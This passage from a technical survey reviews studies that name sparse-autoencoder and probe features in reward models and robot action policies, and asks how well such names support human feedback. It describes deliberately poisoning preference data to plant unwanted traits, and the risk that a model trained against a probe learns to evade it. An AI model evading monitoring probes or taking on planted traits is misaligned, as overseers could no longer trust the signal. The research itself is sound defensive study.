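The units of a language model rarely correspond to single concepts, partly because of the superposition described earlier. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts by rewriting a layer's activity in terms of many more units, only a few of which are active at once. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, use this version:

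z = TopK(W_enc(h − b))

ĥ = W_dec z + b

Here h is the layer's activity at one point in a text, a list of d numbers, and b is a learned offset. The encoder, W_enc, turns h into M numbers, one for each unit, where M is much larger than d. TopK keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero, which makes z sparse. The decoder, W_dec, stores one direction in the layer for each unit. It multiplies each active unit's direction by its value and sums the results to get ĥ, a reconstruction of h. Training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² and uses no human labels.

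Sparsity helps with the mixing problem from earlier, where different sets of features gave the same reward. Suppose a layer has two numbers and every text contains one of two concepts, so h is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). With K = 1, two units that point along the concepts reconstruct every text perfectly. Two units that point along their sum and difference leave an error of 0.5 on every text, so training favours the unmixed pair. But if every text contained both concepts equally, h would always be (1, 1). The sum unit would then reconstruct every text perfectly, and the separate units would leave an error of 1. We should therefore expect a sparse autoencoder to separate concepts only if they often occur apart.

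The units still have no names, so researchers collect the texts that activate each one most and ask a language model what those texts have in common. Zhang and colleagues gave such texts to GPT-4o, which wrote a short explanation and rated from 1 to 5 how consistently the texts fitted one pattern.

### A reward built from units

Zhang and colleagues built SARM, a reward model that contains a sparse autoencoder. They first trained the autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, using about a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. They used only the activity at the end of each sentence, because they wanted units that respond to what a sentence is about rather than to single words. The autoencoder has 16 times as many units as the layer has numbers, which comes to 65,536 units for the larger of their two language models, with 192 active at a time.

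They then removed the decoder and the layers above the autoencoder, and gave each unit a weight:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

This is the linear reward from the driving example, with discovered units in place of φ. Training on about 80,000 comparisons set the weights and adjusted the layers below the autoencoder but left the encoder fixed.

The larger version scored 73.6 out of 100 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models that covers facts, mathematics, safety and other areas. The best other model in the comparison, which was about six times as large, scored 72.5. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a random one of the same size and trained that, the score fell to 68.4. So a reward model of this form can be accurate, although two versions built on a smaller language model scored only 62.5 and 64.2.

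The names are less convincing than the accuracy. These are four of the units, each with one of the texts that activated it:

| Name | Weight | Text that activates the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 | The last line of a chemistry calculation |
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 | "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 | Advice to live frugally and use aliases |
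| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 | Advice to delete the evidence of a theft |

The signs of the weights fit these names. But the second text is a polite closing line with no ethical content, and the third is not offensive, although it could help a criminal. In the conference version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues show a unit named "Profanity" that responds to a description of a foul-mouthed robot, but also to a sentence by someone who has decided to stop swearing, so it seems to respond to swearing as a topic. If a user said they preferred an answer because it didn't swear, a system that relied on this name would lower the score of polite advice on how to give up swearing.

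GPT-4o rated each pattern on the same texts it had used to describe that pattern, so the ratings don't show whether a name fits new texts. Zhang and colleagues present examples but do not report how many units have clear names. They acknowledge that training without labels cannot guarantee units that match the concepts people want. The second stage of training may also blur the units, because it changes the layers that feed the encoder and no longer penalises poor reconstruction. But they named the units after that stage, when the reward model was complete.

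SARM restores the ability to correct one feature at a time, which a reward with unnamed features lacks. Zhang and colleagues found the unit most associated with safe answers in one dataset and multiplied its weight by a constant. On a different dataset, the scores of safe answers to risky questions rose, while the other scores hardly changed. Part of this result was guaranteed, because changing a weight cannot affect the score of an answer for which the unit is inactive. The result is still informative because the unit was active mostly for safe answers to risky questions in a dataset that wasn't used to select it.

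### Contribution and cause in ordinary reward models

Most reward models have no layer of this kind. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) adapted several interpretability tools to ordinary reward models and tried them on two: Skywork-Reward, which produces a single score, and ArmoRM, which combines 19 objectives. Both have 32 layers. The score is again a weighted sum, w · h + b, but here h is the final layer's activity, which consists of 4,096 unnamed numbers.

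Each layer has two parts that add their output to a running total, and h is that total at the end. The score is therefore exactly the sum of one contribution from each of the 64 parts, one from the input, and the constant b. The last few layers of Skywork-Reward contribute most by this measure. The final part of the last layer was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs of answers in every category Nadaf lists for either model.

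Nadaf then tested which parts the score depends on by replacing a part's activity on the preferred answer with its activity on the rejected one. The effect of replacing a part did not match its contribution to the difference in score. For one pair of answers in Skywork-Reward, the largest contributor added 5.60 points to the difference but had almost no effect when replaced, while replacing a part of the first layer changed the score by 30.31. Across the 64 parts, the average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 in Skywork-Reward and −0.03 in ArmoRM. One explanation is that other parts can make up for a late part but not for an early one.

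These correlations come from only three pairs of answers per model. The large early effects are unsurprising, because replacing the first layer's activity with that of a different answer is close to replacing the text. The result still matters for feature queries, because Basu and colleagues' formula treats the feature with the largest contribution as the one responsible. In a linear reward, removing a feature changes the score by exactly its contribution. The same is true of SARM, because its units feed directly into the score. But for a feature deeper inside an ordinary reward model, a large contribution does not show that the score depends on it.

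Nadaf also looked for six concepts chosen in advance, including agreement, confidence and hedging. For each concept, the library finds a direction by comparing the network's activity on contrasting examples, then adds that direction to the activity and records how the score changes. In Skywork-Reward, the score rose linearly with the amount added for all six concepts. Adding one unit of the agreement direction raised the score by about 1 point, while preferred and rejected answers typically differ by 4 to 10 points. In ArmoRM, the effects were about a hundred times smaller in that model's own units, and no concept aligned closely with the reward.

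The straight lines may not show that Skywork-Reward has nameable features, because adding confidence raised the score by 0.77 per unit and adding hedging raised it by 0.71, although the two are nearly opposites. The directions may share something unrelated to their names, such as the general style of the examples. The library can also rank the units of a sparse autoencoder by how well they line up with the reward, but Nadaf had not yet run that analysis. So the study measures only concepts that somebody had already thought of, and does not establish what else is in the two models.

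### Finding features in the comparisons

A reward model can learn only from differences between the answers people compared. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, therefore look for features in the comparisons. They use an existing network to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers, and train a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two answers' embeddings. A unit in the autoencoder is positive if the first answer has more of its feature and negative if the second does. The autoencoder has only 32 units, and about four are active for each pair. Larger numbers mostly produced duplicate features, probably because answers to the same question differ in a limited number of ways.

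The researchers applied the method to seven datasets, including votes from the chatbot comparison site LMArena and upvotes from Reddit. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right.

Movva and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how much of people's preferences the units explain. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. A weighted sum of the units reached an average of 0.672, and a reward model that they trained on the same data reached 0.766. On average, the units achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing and 84% of the improvement possible with the full embeddings, which is a lot for four active units per pair. But about a third of the reward model's improvement comes from outside the list, so people could not point to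 that part in a feature query.

The naming is more careful than in SARM. Movva and colleagues give GPT-5 five pairs that strongly activate a unit, and it describes how the answers differ. They do this five times with different pairs. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then uses each description to judge which answer in each of 300 new pairs has more of the feature. They keep the description whose judgements correlate best with the unit's values, and discard the unit if even that correlation could be due to chance.

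On average, 19.6 of the 32 units passed. The same procedure named only 12.7 of 32 individual numbers from the embeddings, so the autoencoder made the features easier to describe. But the test sets a low standard. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 units, a description can pass with a correlation of about 0.18, which means it accounts for about 3% of the variation in the unit. The average correlation was 0.33, or about 11% of the variation. Errors by GPT-5-mini lower these figures, as does its restriction to three answers (first, second or neither). Still, a unit can pass even if its name leaves out most of what it responds to, and Movva and colleagues describe the names as only a starting point.

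They also compared the units with explanations that annotators wrote for their choices in one dataset, Community Alignment. The method never uses these explanations. For 5,000 pairs, a language model checked whether the explanation matched any of the pair's active units. It found a match for 60.4% of explanations, compared with 33.3% for four inactive units picked at random. This is the best evidence here that discovered features can overlap with the ones people talk about. But the matching was generous, since a third of explanations matched randomly picked inactive units, and an explanation that matches a unit may still be wrong about what drove the choice.

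Three outside machine-learning researchers rated all 47 features they reviewed as interpretable and 41 as helpful. These researchers are similar to the engineers described earlier, so their ratings do not show that ordinary users would understand the features.

### Acting on the names

Feature names can expose preferences that a reward model should not learn. On LMArena, an answer that refused the user's request was 31 percentage points less likely to win, after controlling for length. In the most extreme examples, the request was toxic and voters tended to choose an unsafe answer over the refusal. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs that most activated the refusal feature and trained a new reward model. The new model scored 46.2% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, compared with 8.9% for the original and 25% for guessing. Performance elsewhere did not clearly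 change.

This is the 37% gain in the paper's summary, measured in percentage points. It shows that a feature's name can be good enough to find harmful examples without anyone reading the whole dataset. The repaired model is still poor compared with the models in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, which all scored above 80% on the same questions.

Another feature's name is correct but can mislead. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, the reason seemed to be that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. Someone who saw only the name and the number might instead conclude that the annotators disliked environmentalism, though 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even in answers to questions about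 the environment.

The method can also estimate separate weights for each annotator. For annotator a and unit j, the probability of choosing the first answer is

P = σ(α + β_{j,a} z_j + γℓ)

Here σ is the function that turns a score into a probability, ℓ is the difference in length, and α and γ are constants that are the same for every annotator. The personal weights β_{j,a} vary around an average for the whole dataset. They varied most for the choice between paragraphs and bullet points. Annotators strongly preferred bullet points on average, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

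Movva and colleagues then personalised only that weight, using up to 16 of each person's conversations. This raised the AUC on the same people's other conversations by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, and methods that adapt to everything about a user may well achieve more. But those methods, such as the personal weights on unnamed features that Barreto and colleagues studied, do not let a designer choose what to adapt. With named features, a company could adapt the layout of answers to each user while leaving political content unchanged.

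### Removing a concept from the learning signal

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, presents a way to inspect a set of comparisons before training on it. In the main experiments, the researchers used DPO to train the language model Llama-3.1-8B directly on comparisons from Dolci, a public dataset. DPO needs no separate reward model; the reward is implicit in how much more likely training makes an answer.

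A sparse autoencoder can split one idea across many narrow units, so Bhalla and colleagues group units that tend to be active together. For each group of units, they measure how much more active it is in preferred answers than in rejected ones. They then calculate

Δ = (average difference within a cluster of similar examples) − (average difference in the remaining examples)

The subtraction removes effects that apply to the whole dataset, such as preferred answers activating more units because they are longer. One view groups similar prompts, which helps separate refusals of dangerous requests from refusals of harmless ones, and the other groups pairs of answers on similar topics. An interactive display ranks the strongest results, with examples and descriptions written by GPT-5-mini.

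The display's predictions were fairly accurate. Bhalla and colleagues trained the model and compared its answers before and after. The predicted changes explained 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9) in the view based on answers, and 58% in the view based on prompts. This test is more demanding than judging whether a description sounds right, but it checks the groups of units and not their names.

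If users see a concept they do not want the model to learn, they can remove it from the learning signal. One way, called reward shaping, subtracts a score for the concept from the reward:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λs(x, y)

Here s(x, y) measures how strongly answer y to request x expresses the concept, and λ sets how much to subtract. Reversing the sign encourages the concept instead. The alternatives are to filter the training data, to add a prompt during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, or to push the model's internal activity towards the concept during training. In the last two, the prompt or the push already produces the behaviour, so training puts less pressure on the model to learn it.

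Bhalla and colleagues tested these methods by poisoning the data. They rewrote 5% of the example answers used in an earlier stage of training, and replaced the comparisons for 5% of prompts, so that the preferred answers showed an unwanted trait. The traits were cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding conflict and mentioning goblins. After training on this data, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to one set of test prompts. All four methods substantially reduced the traits, but filtering out individual tokens worked less well for traits spread across a whole answer.

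This test covers removing traits but not discovering them, because the researchers knew which traits they had planted and built the detectors from new examples written to show each one. When OpenAI dealt with its own goblin problem, the hard part was finding the cause.

Bhalla and colleagues also tested discovery in a case study on safety. The display indicated that Dolci taught models to comply with unsafe requests, and models trained on it did refuse fewer harmful requests than before. The researchers then used reward shaping to encourage refusal. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it was the only method they tried that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones.

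Other concepts were harder to isolate. Reducing one kind of formatting, such as bold text, often reduced emoji, tables and other formatting too. Methods based on sparse autoencoder units had fewer of these side effects but removed less formatting overall, perhaps because the autoencoder had split "bold" into several units and the method used only some of them. The display also showed four problems tied to particular prompts, including flattery in answers about physics and invented links in answers on sensitive topics. The best method reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant.

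Subtracting a concept's score works cleanly only if that concept is independent of the others in the reward. Flattery about physics is presumably part of a wider tendency to flatter, which the model had before it was trained on these comparisons.

### A feature query over discovered features

Choosing which concepts to remove resembles answering a feature query, because a person looks at named features and gives feedback on them. But Basu and colleagues asked passengers which feature had driven one of their own choices, whereas Bhalla and colleagues ask which features should count at all, across thousands of choices made by other people or by AI systems. Answering that doesn't require working out what caused a preference, so it avoids the doubts about self-knowledge raised by the stocking study. Removing a concept is closer to marking a feature as irrelevant, as in the experiments by Peng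 and colleagues, but one mark affects a whole dataset.

Movva and colleagues' method could also support the original kind of query. Their autoencoder works on differences between answers, so a unit's value z_j and weight β_j can replace ΔΦ_f and θ_f in Basu and colleagues' formula. An annotator could choose an answer, see the names of the four or so active units, and pick the one most responsible for the choice. With SARM, a designer would first have to cut the 192 active units to the few that contribute most to the difference in score.

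None of these studies asked annotators such a question, but their results suggest how asking it might go wrong. Even with generous matching, about 40% of the written explanations matched none of the active units, so the list would need a "none of these" option. If a unit's name describes only a small part of what the unit responds to, an honest answer would also change the weight of everything else the unit responds to.

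### Choosing the concept first

In *Features as Rewards*, also from Goodfire, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) chose a concept at the start, so they didn't have to name features afterwards. The concept was hallucination, meaning false claims that a language model makes up. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched the web and labelled claims by the language model Gemma 3 12B as supported or not. The researchers then trained probes, small networks that read Gemma's internal activity, to predict these labels. One probe finds claims in the text and another estimates how likely each is to be false.

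When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma must keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes, trained on Gemini's grades of earlier attempts, estimate whether a retraction or correction is good. Their estimates supply the main part of the reward, which Prasad and colleagues multiply by Gemma's own ratings of whether the text is readable and on topic.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of these 58 points, 10 came from the model making fewer false claims and 13 from its corrections and retractions. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which seems to have made the model more careful in the rest. The full system also generated 32 possible corrections for each flagged claim and used the probes to choose among them. The 58% reduction therefore depends on running the model with its probes, and most of the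 benefit would disappear if a company used the trained model alone.

The probes succeeded more clearly at reducing cost. Using them to compute rewards for the first 300 steps of training cost about $3,818, while Gemini with web search would have cost an estimated $344,064, or about 90 times as much. The probes also chose better corrections than Gemma did when it graded its own attempts in words, by nearly 15 percentage points when there were 256 attempts to choose from. Gemma's internal activity therefore contains information about its mistakes that is missing from its written grades.

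Training a model against a probe could teach it to evade the probe. To make that harder, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, whose activity the training could not change. They saw no sign that the trained model had learned to evade the probes, but they accept that it might with longer training. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation, so the system could have learned some of Gemini's errors without the results showing it. The researchers did, however, check samples by hand.

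As with feature traces, people name the concept before measuring it, so nobody has to guess what a unit means. However, the probe may learn something that only correlates with the labels, and someone has to think of the concept first. OpenAI could easily have trained a probe for goblins, but it had no reason to before the habit appeared.

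## Can the features a robot learns from cameras and joints be named?

In 2018, Basu and colleagues limited feature queries to interpretable features. The exception they had in mind was a network that learns from sensorimotor data such as camera images and joint angles. By late 2026, researchers could name some of what such networks represent, mainly the stage a task has reached and which way the arm will move next. But they found these features in networks that choose a robot's actions, not in networks that predict what people want.

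### Where the words are

Most of this work studies vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA is a vision-language model that engineers have further trained on recordings of expert robot control, so that it produces actions from camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate". Roboticists call a network that chooses actions a policy.

OpenVLA uses one language model for everything and outputs each action as seven codes, each with 256 possible values. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, has a vision-language backbone and a second network called the action expert. The action expert starts from random noise and refines it in steps into a short series of movements.

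The backbone's features should be easier to name because the backbone still has a vocabulary. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) uses this vocabulary to name single neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the network's activity, and comparing that list with the vocabulary shows which words the neuron makes more likely. For one neuron, these included "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys". In samples of ten neurons per layer, such patterns were about as common after robot training as before it, although the trained model outputs only action codes. The standard was lenient, since only four of a neuron's top 30 words had to fit the pattern.

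An action expert has no vocabulary to compare its features with. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, add that these features are harder to test, because a changed movement may be noise and researchers have to run the whole task to find out. But words and movements are not cleanly separated. Häon and colleagues found action codes among neurons' top vocabulary entries in every layer, though most often in the last.

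### Naming units from recordings

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on both models and watched recordings to see when each unit was active. They linked 95 of 120 randomly chosen units to a recognisable event or scene. In LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, one unit was active when the robot grasped or placed an object, another while it carried an object, and a third when its hand was directly above an object it was about to grasp.

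However, most units were tied to particular scenes or recordings. A classifier trained on 30 hand-labelled units rated 97% of the backbone's units as memorised in the version of π0.5 trained on LIBERO, and 89% in a version trained on DROID, a more varied set of real-world recordings. A unit that responds to only one kitchen may be easy to describe, but it is no use in a question about any other kitchen. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) extends this method to models that also predict future camera images, again starting from hand-checked units.

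Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, argue that the high rate of memorisation comes partly from the method. Swann and colleagues averaged the network's activity over each whole camera frame and its instruction, whereas Ahmed and colleagues analysed every image patch, word and action separately. They also replaced the human describer with a rule. They listed concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closes next", and measured

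precision = (cases where the unit is active and the concept is true) / (cases where the unit is active)

recall = (cases where the unit is active and the concept is true) / (cases where the concept is true)

A unit gets a name if its precision is at least 0.9 and its recall at least 0.05, and keeps it only if it passes again on new recordings. In π0.5, 42 to 53 concepts per simulated task passed, compared with 13 to 16 for individual numbers in a layer under the same rule.

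This tests a name much better than finding a pattern in the examples that suggested it. But the low recall threshold would be a problem in a feature query. A unit named "bowl grasped" can pass even if it is inactive 95% of the time the robot is holding the bowl. Suppose the robot holds the bowl for 100 frames in each of two runs, and the unit is active for 5 of those frames in one run and 50 in the other. The user sees no difference in grasping, but the query formula multiplies the feature's weight by a difference of 45.

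The results also give only mixed support to the idea that motor parts are harder to name. On a physical arm running π0.5, the rule yielded 14 named concepts in the backbone and 5 in the action expert when the task was to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. For stacking cups, it yielded 6 in the backbone and 8 in the expert. The names found in the expert are less informative than these counts suggest, because by the last refining step more than half of the variation in the expert's activity copies the action it is about to output. The rule yielded no named concepts in the expert at the first step, when its input is still noise.

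### Does changing a feature change the robot?

A unit's name can fit every recording and still describe something the robot does not use. Researchers test for this by changing the unit while the robot is working. When Swann and colleagues strengthened the unit for being above an object, the simulated robot hovered over the object instead of picking it up. When they strengthened the unit for carrying, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination. Both effects fit the names, but many other units with equally clear patterns had weak or unpredictable effects.

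Häon and colleagues tried groups of neurons named "low", "high", "slow" and "fast" on a physical arm carrying soft toys. "Low" produced the lowest paths and "slow" the smallest movements per step, while "high" and "fast" made little difference. The speed test compared only the model's proposed movements, which the arm did not carry out. They also warn that a group of neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", which a user would want to keep separate.

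Ahmed and colleagues got the most precise control. In OpenVLA, holding a single unit at a high value made the simulated arm move in the named direction in at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%, for 12 of 14 kinds of motion. In π0.5, the same procedure had the opposite effect. Turning up a unit that was reliably active before the arm moved in one direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. The unit's name accurately describes the movement it predicts, but a designer who turned up the unit because a user wanted more of that movement would get less of it.

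Jin and colleagues removed units instead. They chose units whose activity changed at recurring events, such as a grasp or a release, and removed one at a time. The table gives the average success rates in simulation:

| Part of the network | Nothing removed | Event-related unit removed | Random unit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 95.8% |
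| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

Removing any single unit from the backbone had little effect, so this test cannot confirm the names given to its units. Removing one unit from the action expert could ruin the whole task, but that does not confirm a name such as "release" either. Units chosen for events in one task were almost as important for other tasks, so they probably contribute to movement in general. Jin and colleagues conclude that the meaning of individual units remains unclear.

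### The soup, or the place where the soup was?

A more basic doubt is that a feature named after an object may instead represent the object's usual position. In the recordings that train a robot, an object such as a soup tin usually stands in much the same place. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) point out in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that the object and its position therefore vary together in every learned feature, so changing one feature cannot show which of the two it represents.

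The researchers recorded a policy's internal activity during one task and inserted it while the robot was viewing a different scene with a different instruction. π0.5 repeated the path from the old task 99.6% of the time, while two other VLAs did so only 52% and 57% of the time. If the activity had represented "pick up the soup", the robot should have looked for the soup in the new scene. In tests with a physical arm, the researchers moved the target block by 10 to 15 centimetres. The arm went to the old position in all 50 attempts, where it picked up the wrong block if one was there and otherwise closed on nothing.

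This is the earlier problem of the laptop and the spot on the table, now in a network with billions of parameters. Grant and colleagues replaced the activity of whole layers, so they did not show that any named unit stands for a place. But names checked only on recordings with a fixed layout remain doubtful. In their simulated tests of π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues moved objects by up to 13 centimetres and rotated them, which makes their names for objects and grasps more credible.

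### Features that take time or have no word

A photograph of an open gripper above a bowl does not show whether the robot is about to grasp the bowl or has just let go. The unit that Swann and colleagues linked to the moment before a grasp sometimes also became active after a release, if the arm returned to the same position. Jin and colleagues had to include how far the task had progressed to tell such events apart. Their method finds events from the path of the robot's hand, so it would still miss an object slipping in the gripper.

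*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) separates features that can be judged at one moment from those that require the whole run. Holding a bowl is the first kind and recovering from a failed grasp is the second, so a feature query about recovery would need a video clip as well as a name.

Other features have no everyday name. One unit in the DROID version of π0.5 became active whenever the robot moved from one part of a task to the next, 16 times while it moved eight bottles. Swann and colleagues call it a "sub-task checkpoint". An engineer can learn to use that term, but a user seems unlikely to prefer one run to another because of its sub-task checkpoints.

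Some features take more than one number to represent, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder tends to split them across several units. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) replaces single units with blocks of three numbers that switch on and off together. One block tracked the robot hand's position in space, although π0.5 receives only joint angles. Changing the blocks for the object named in the instruction made the robot put a different object in the basket in 93% of 60 trials, compared with 75% when ordinary units were changed.

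Blocks could also work in a feature query. If a block z had weights w in the reward, its contribution to a preference would be w · Δz, which stays the same however the block's three numbers are rotated. The mixing problem would then matter only between blocks. But from the answer "because of where the hand was," the robot would learn only that position mattered, not whether the user wanted the hand higher or further left.

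The same study gives unusually direct evidence that a feature extending over time means what its name suggests. One block was active while the robot corrected a missed grasp. The researchers retrained π0.5 without the 1.4% of training data in which the block indicated a recovery. They then closed the gripper by hand before a grasp and timed how long the robot took to reopen it. The average rose from 1.9 to 14.3 seconds in the paper's text, but from 3.1 to 12.9 seconds in its table. The robot still completed all 20 ordinary trials, so the retraining had slowed recovery without harming the rest of the task.

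### Can a robot's reward be split into reasons?

Even a perfectly named unit in a policy describes only what the robot perceives or is about to do. A feature query also needs a weight for how much the user cares about that feature. A designer could use named units as reward features and learn their weights from comparisons, but none of these studies tried that.

Robometer, the general-purpose reward model from Liang and colleagues, predicts progress, whether the task has succeeded, and which of two videos is better. The progress score is a weighted sum of ten levels of progress, where each level's weight is the probability the network assigns to it. The levels show how much progress the robot has made but not why, so a robot that is slow to reach the cup and one that has dropped it could get the same ten probabilities.

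Robometer scores every frame, so the score can also be split by time. A robot could find the moment when its score fell, show the user that part of the video and ask what went wrong, but it would still have no feature to link the answer to.

Some reasons for a preference may not affect the score at all. Liang and colleagues give Robometer eight frames spread evenly over each video, whatever its length, to keep it from using length as a sign of quality. A fast run and a slow run along the same path can produce the same eight frames, so the model may be unable to learn the preference of a user who finds the robot frighteningly fast.

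### Rewards built to be readable

The alternative is to make the reward readable from the start. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learn a reward from comparisons in the form of a decision tree. At each moment, the tree asks questions such as "Is the distance to the laptop at least 30 centimetres?" and follows the answers to an endpoint, or leaf, which has a fixed reward. The total reward is

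R = r₁n₁ + r₂n₂ + … + r_m n_m

where n is the number of time steps that the robot spends in each leaf, r is that leaf's reward and m is the number of leaves. This is the familiar weighted sum, with time spent in a describable situation as the feature.

Each question in the tree compares one input with a threshold, so the tree is only as readable as its inputs. "Distance to the laptop" makes sense to a user, but "brightness of pixel 5,012" does not. A tree therefore depends on the same assumption as a feature query and cannot by itself make camera images understandable.

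A reward tree also loses accuracy, because the reward is constant within each leaf. If the true reward rises evenly from 0 beside the laptop to 1 at 30 centimetres, a tree with two equal steps can be wrong by up to 0.25, and one with ten steps by up to 0.05. Ten steps for each of the seven driving features would take up to 10 million leaves, too many for anyone to read. Bewley and Lecue choose the size of the tree by adding a penalty, αm, to its prediction error, so a larger α gives a smaller tree that fits people's choices less closely. They report that trees learned well from few comparisons in several simulated tasks, with both artificial and human feedback, but sometimes failed.

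Even a short tree with clear inputs can leave a feature query without a definite answer. Suppose a robot carries a cup in two runs of equal length, and its reward has three leaves:

| | Near the laptop | Away from it, cup tilted | Away from it, cup upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in run A minus steps in run B | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Reward per step | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Points in favour of A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
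| Reward per step, raised by 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Points in favour of A | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Raising every leaf's reward by 1 adds the same amount to both runs, so A stays 6 points ahead and comparing runs could not distinguish the two versions. In the first version, avoiding the laptop accounts for half of the preference, and in the second it accounts for none. The designer would have to choose a zero point before asking which leaf was responsible, or examine the tree's questions instead.

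### Asking ordinary users

None of these studies describes using features discovered in a robot's network in feature queries to ordinary users. In the work by Häon and by Swann, researchers named the units. Ahmed and colleagues used a rule to name them, and Jin and colleagues had a vision-language model describe the events.

When the system built by Ahmed and colleagues detects a failure, a language model writes a short note based only on the named units. This note is the closest thing to an explanation for users. The model might write, for example, that the policy decided to close the gripper but never represented the bowl as grasped. The notes were right about the kind of failure in 15 of 48 cases with OpenVLA and in 3 of 8 on the physical stove task. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors in simulation mainly to the limited list of concepts. On the physical robot, units for holding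 the lid also became active briefly when the robot had never grasped it, so a user who relied on the note might wrongly blame the way the robot put the lid down.

If a feature has no name, a robot could show a person two clips, one with the feature turned up and one with it turned down, and ask whether the difference mattered. This would suit movements better than a label or a photograph, but it would require a unit that changes one thing at a time. The experiments with π0.5's action expert suggest that such a unit will be hard to find.

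## How good must an explanation of a feature be before feedback can rest on it?

Researchers have named features in reward models and in robots' networks, but they have accepted very different evidence for the names. Some relied on a pattern that a language model noticed in a handful of texts, while others required a precision of 0.9 on new recordings. Feedback needs its own standard, with four parts:

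| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Faithful | The name predicts when the feature is active in new cases, and changing the feature changes the reward as the name implies |
| Complete | Little of the reward depends on parts without names |
| Stable | Retraining or resizing the tool gives the same features |
| Usable | An ordinary person who knows the name can judge the feature's part in a preference |

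Faithfulness and usability matter whether a person writes the features or a tool finds them. Completeness and stability matter more when a tool finds them, because a designer who writes a list knows what is on it and can leave it unchanged. Most of the evidence on all four comes from sparse autoencoders trained on language models.

### Does the name fit the feature?

Researchers usually score a unit's description by how well a language model can use it to predict which new texts will activate the unit. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether this score distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one. They made untrained versions of the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, by replacing the weights with random numbers. They trained sparse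 autoencoders on both versions and scored the descriptions of 100 units from each autoencoder.

In the larger models, trained and random networks had similar scores. The scores fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced the input for each word with fresh noise, so the test does measure something, but only whether a name fits a unit. A name can fit even a very simple unit, and units from the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few. A random network still produces similar activity each time it receives the same word, so an autoencoder can find a unit for "lorry" even if the network has learned nothing about lorries. Heap and colleagues consider the scores useful but insufficient, and recommend comparing every result with a random network.

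Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead. In one version, each unit's direction had to stay close to its random starting point throughout training. Descriptions of this version's units scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. This version also did as well at editing facts (0.73 against 0.72), for example changing the country a model gives for Paris to Japan while leaving the language as French.

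The restriction was looser than it sounds, because up to 36% of each direction's squared length could still come from training. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score dropped to around 0.6. So training does improve the units, but the usual scores differ little between a good autoencoder and a mediocre one. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders.

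The scores also make names look more reliable than they would be in use, because half of the texts in Korznikov and colleagues' test activate the unit. Suppose a name is right for 90% of the texts that activate a unit and 90% of those that don't, but the unit is active in only 10 of 1,000 real answers. The name then fits 9 of those 10 answers, but also 99 of the other 990. If users gave this name as a reason in their own words, the unit would be active in only about 8% of the answers that fit the name. A query that offers only the names of active units avoids most of this problem, because the name then fits nine times out of ten.

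The other half of the test is to change the feature. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models and gave each autoencoder two scores. The first measured how well descriptions predicted when units were active. For the second, the researchers strengthened a unit while the model was writing (steering), and a language model rated whether the text expressed the unit's concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

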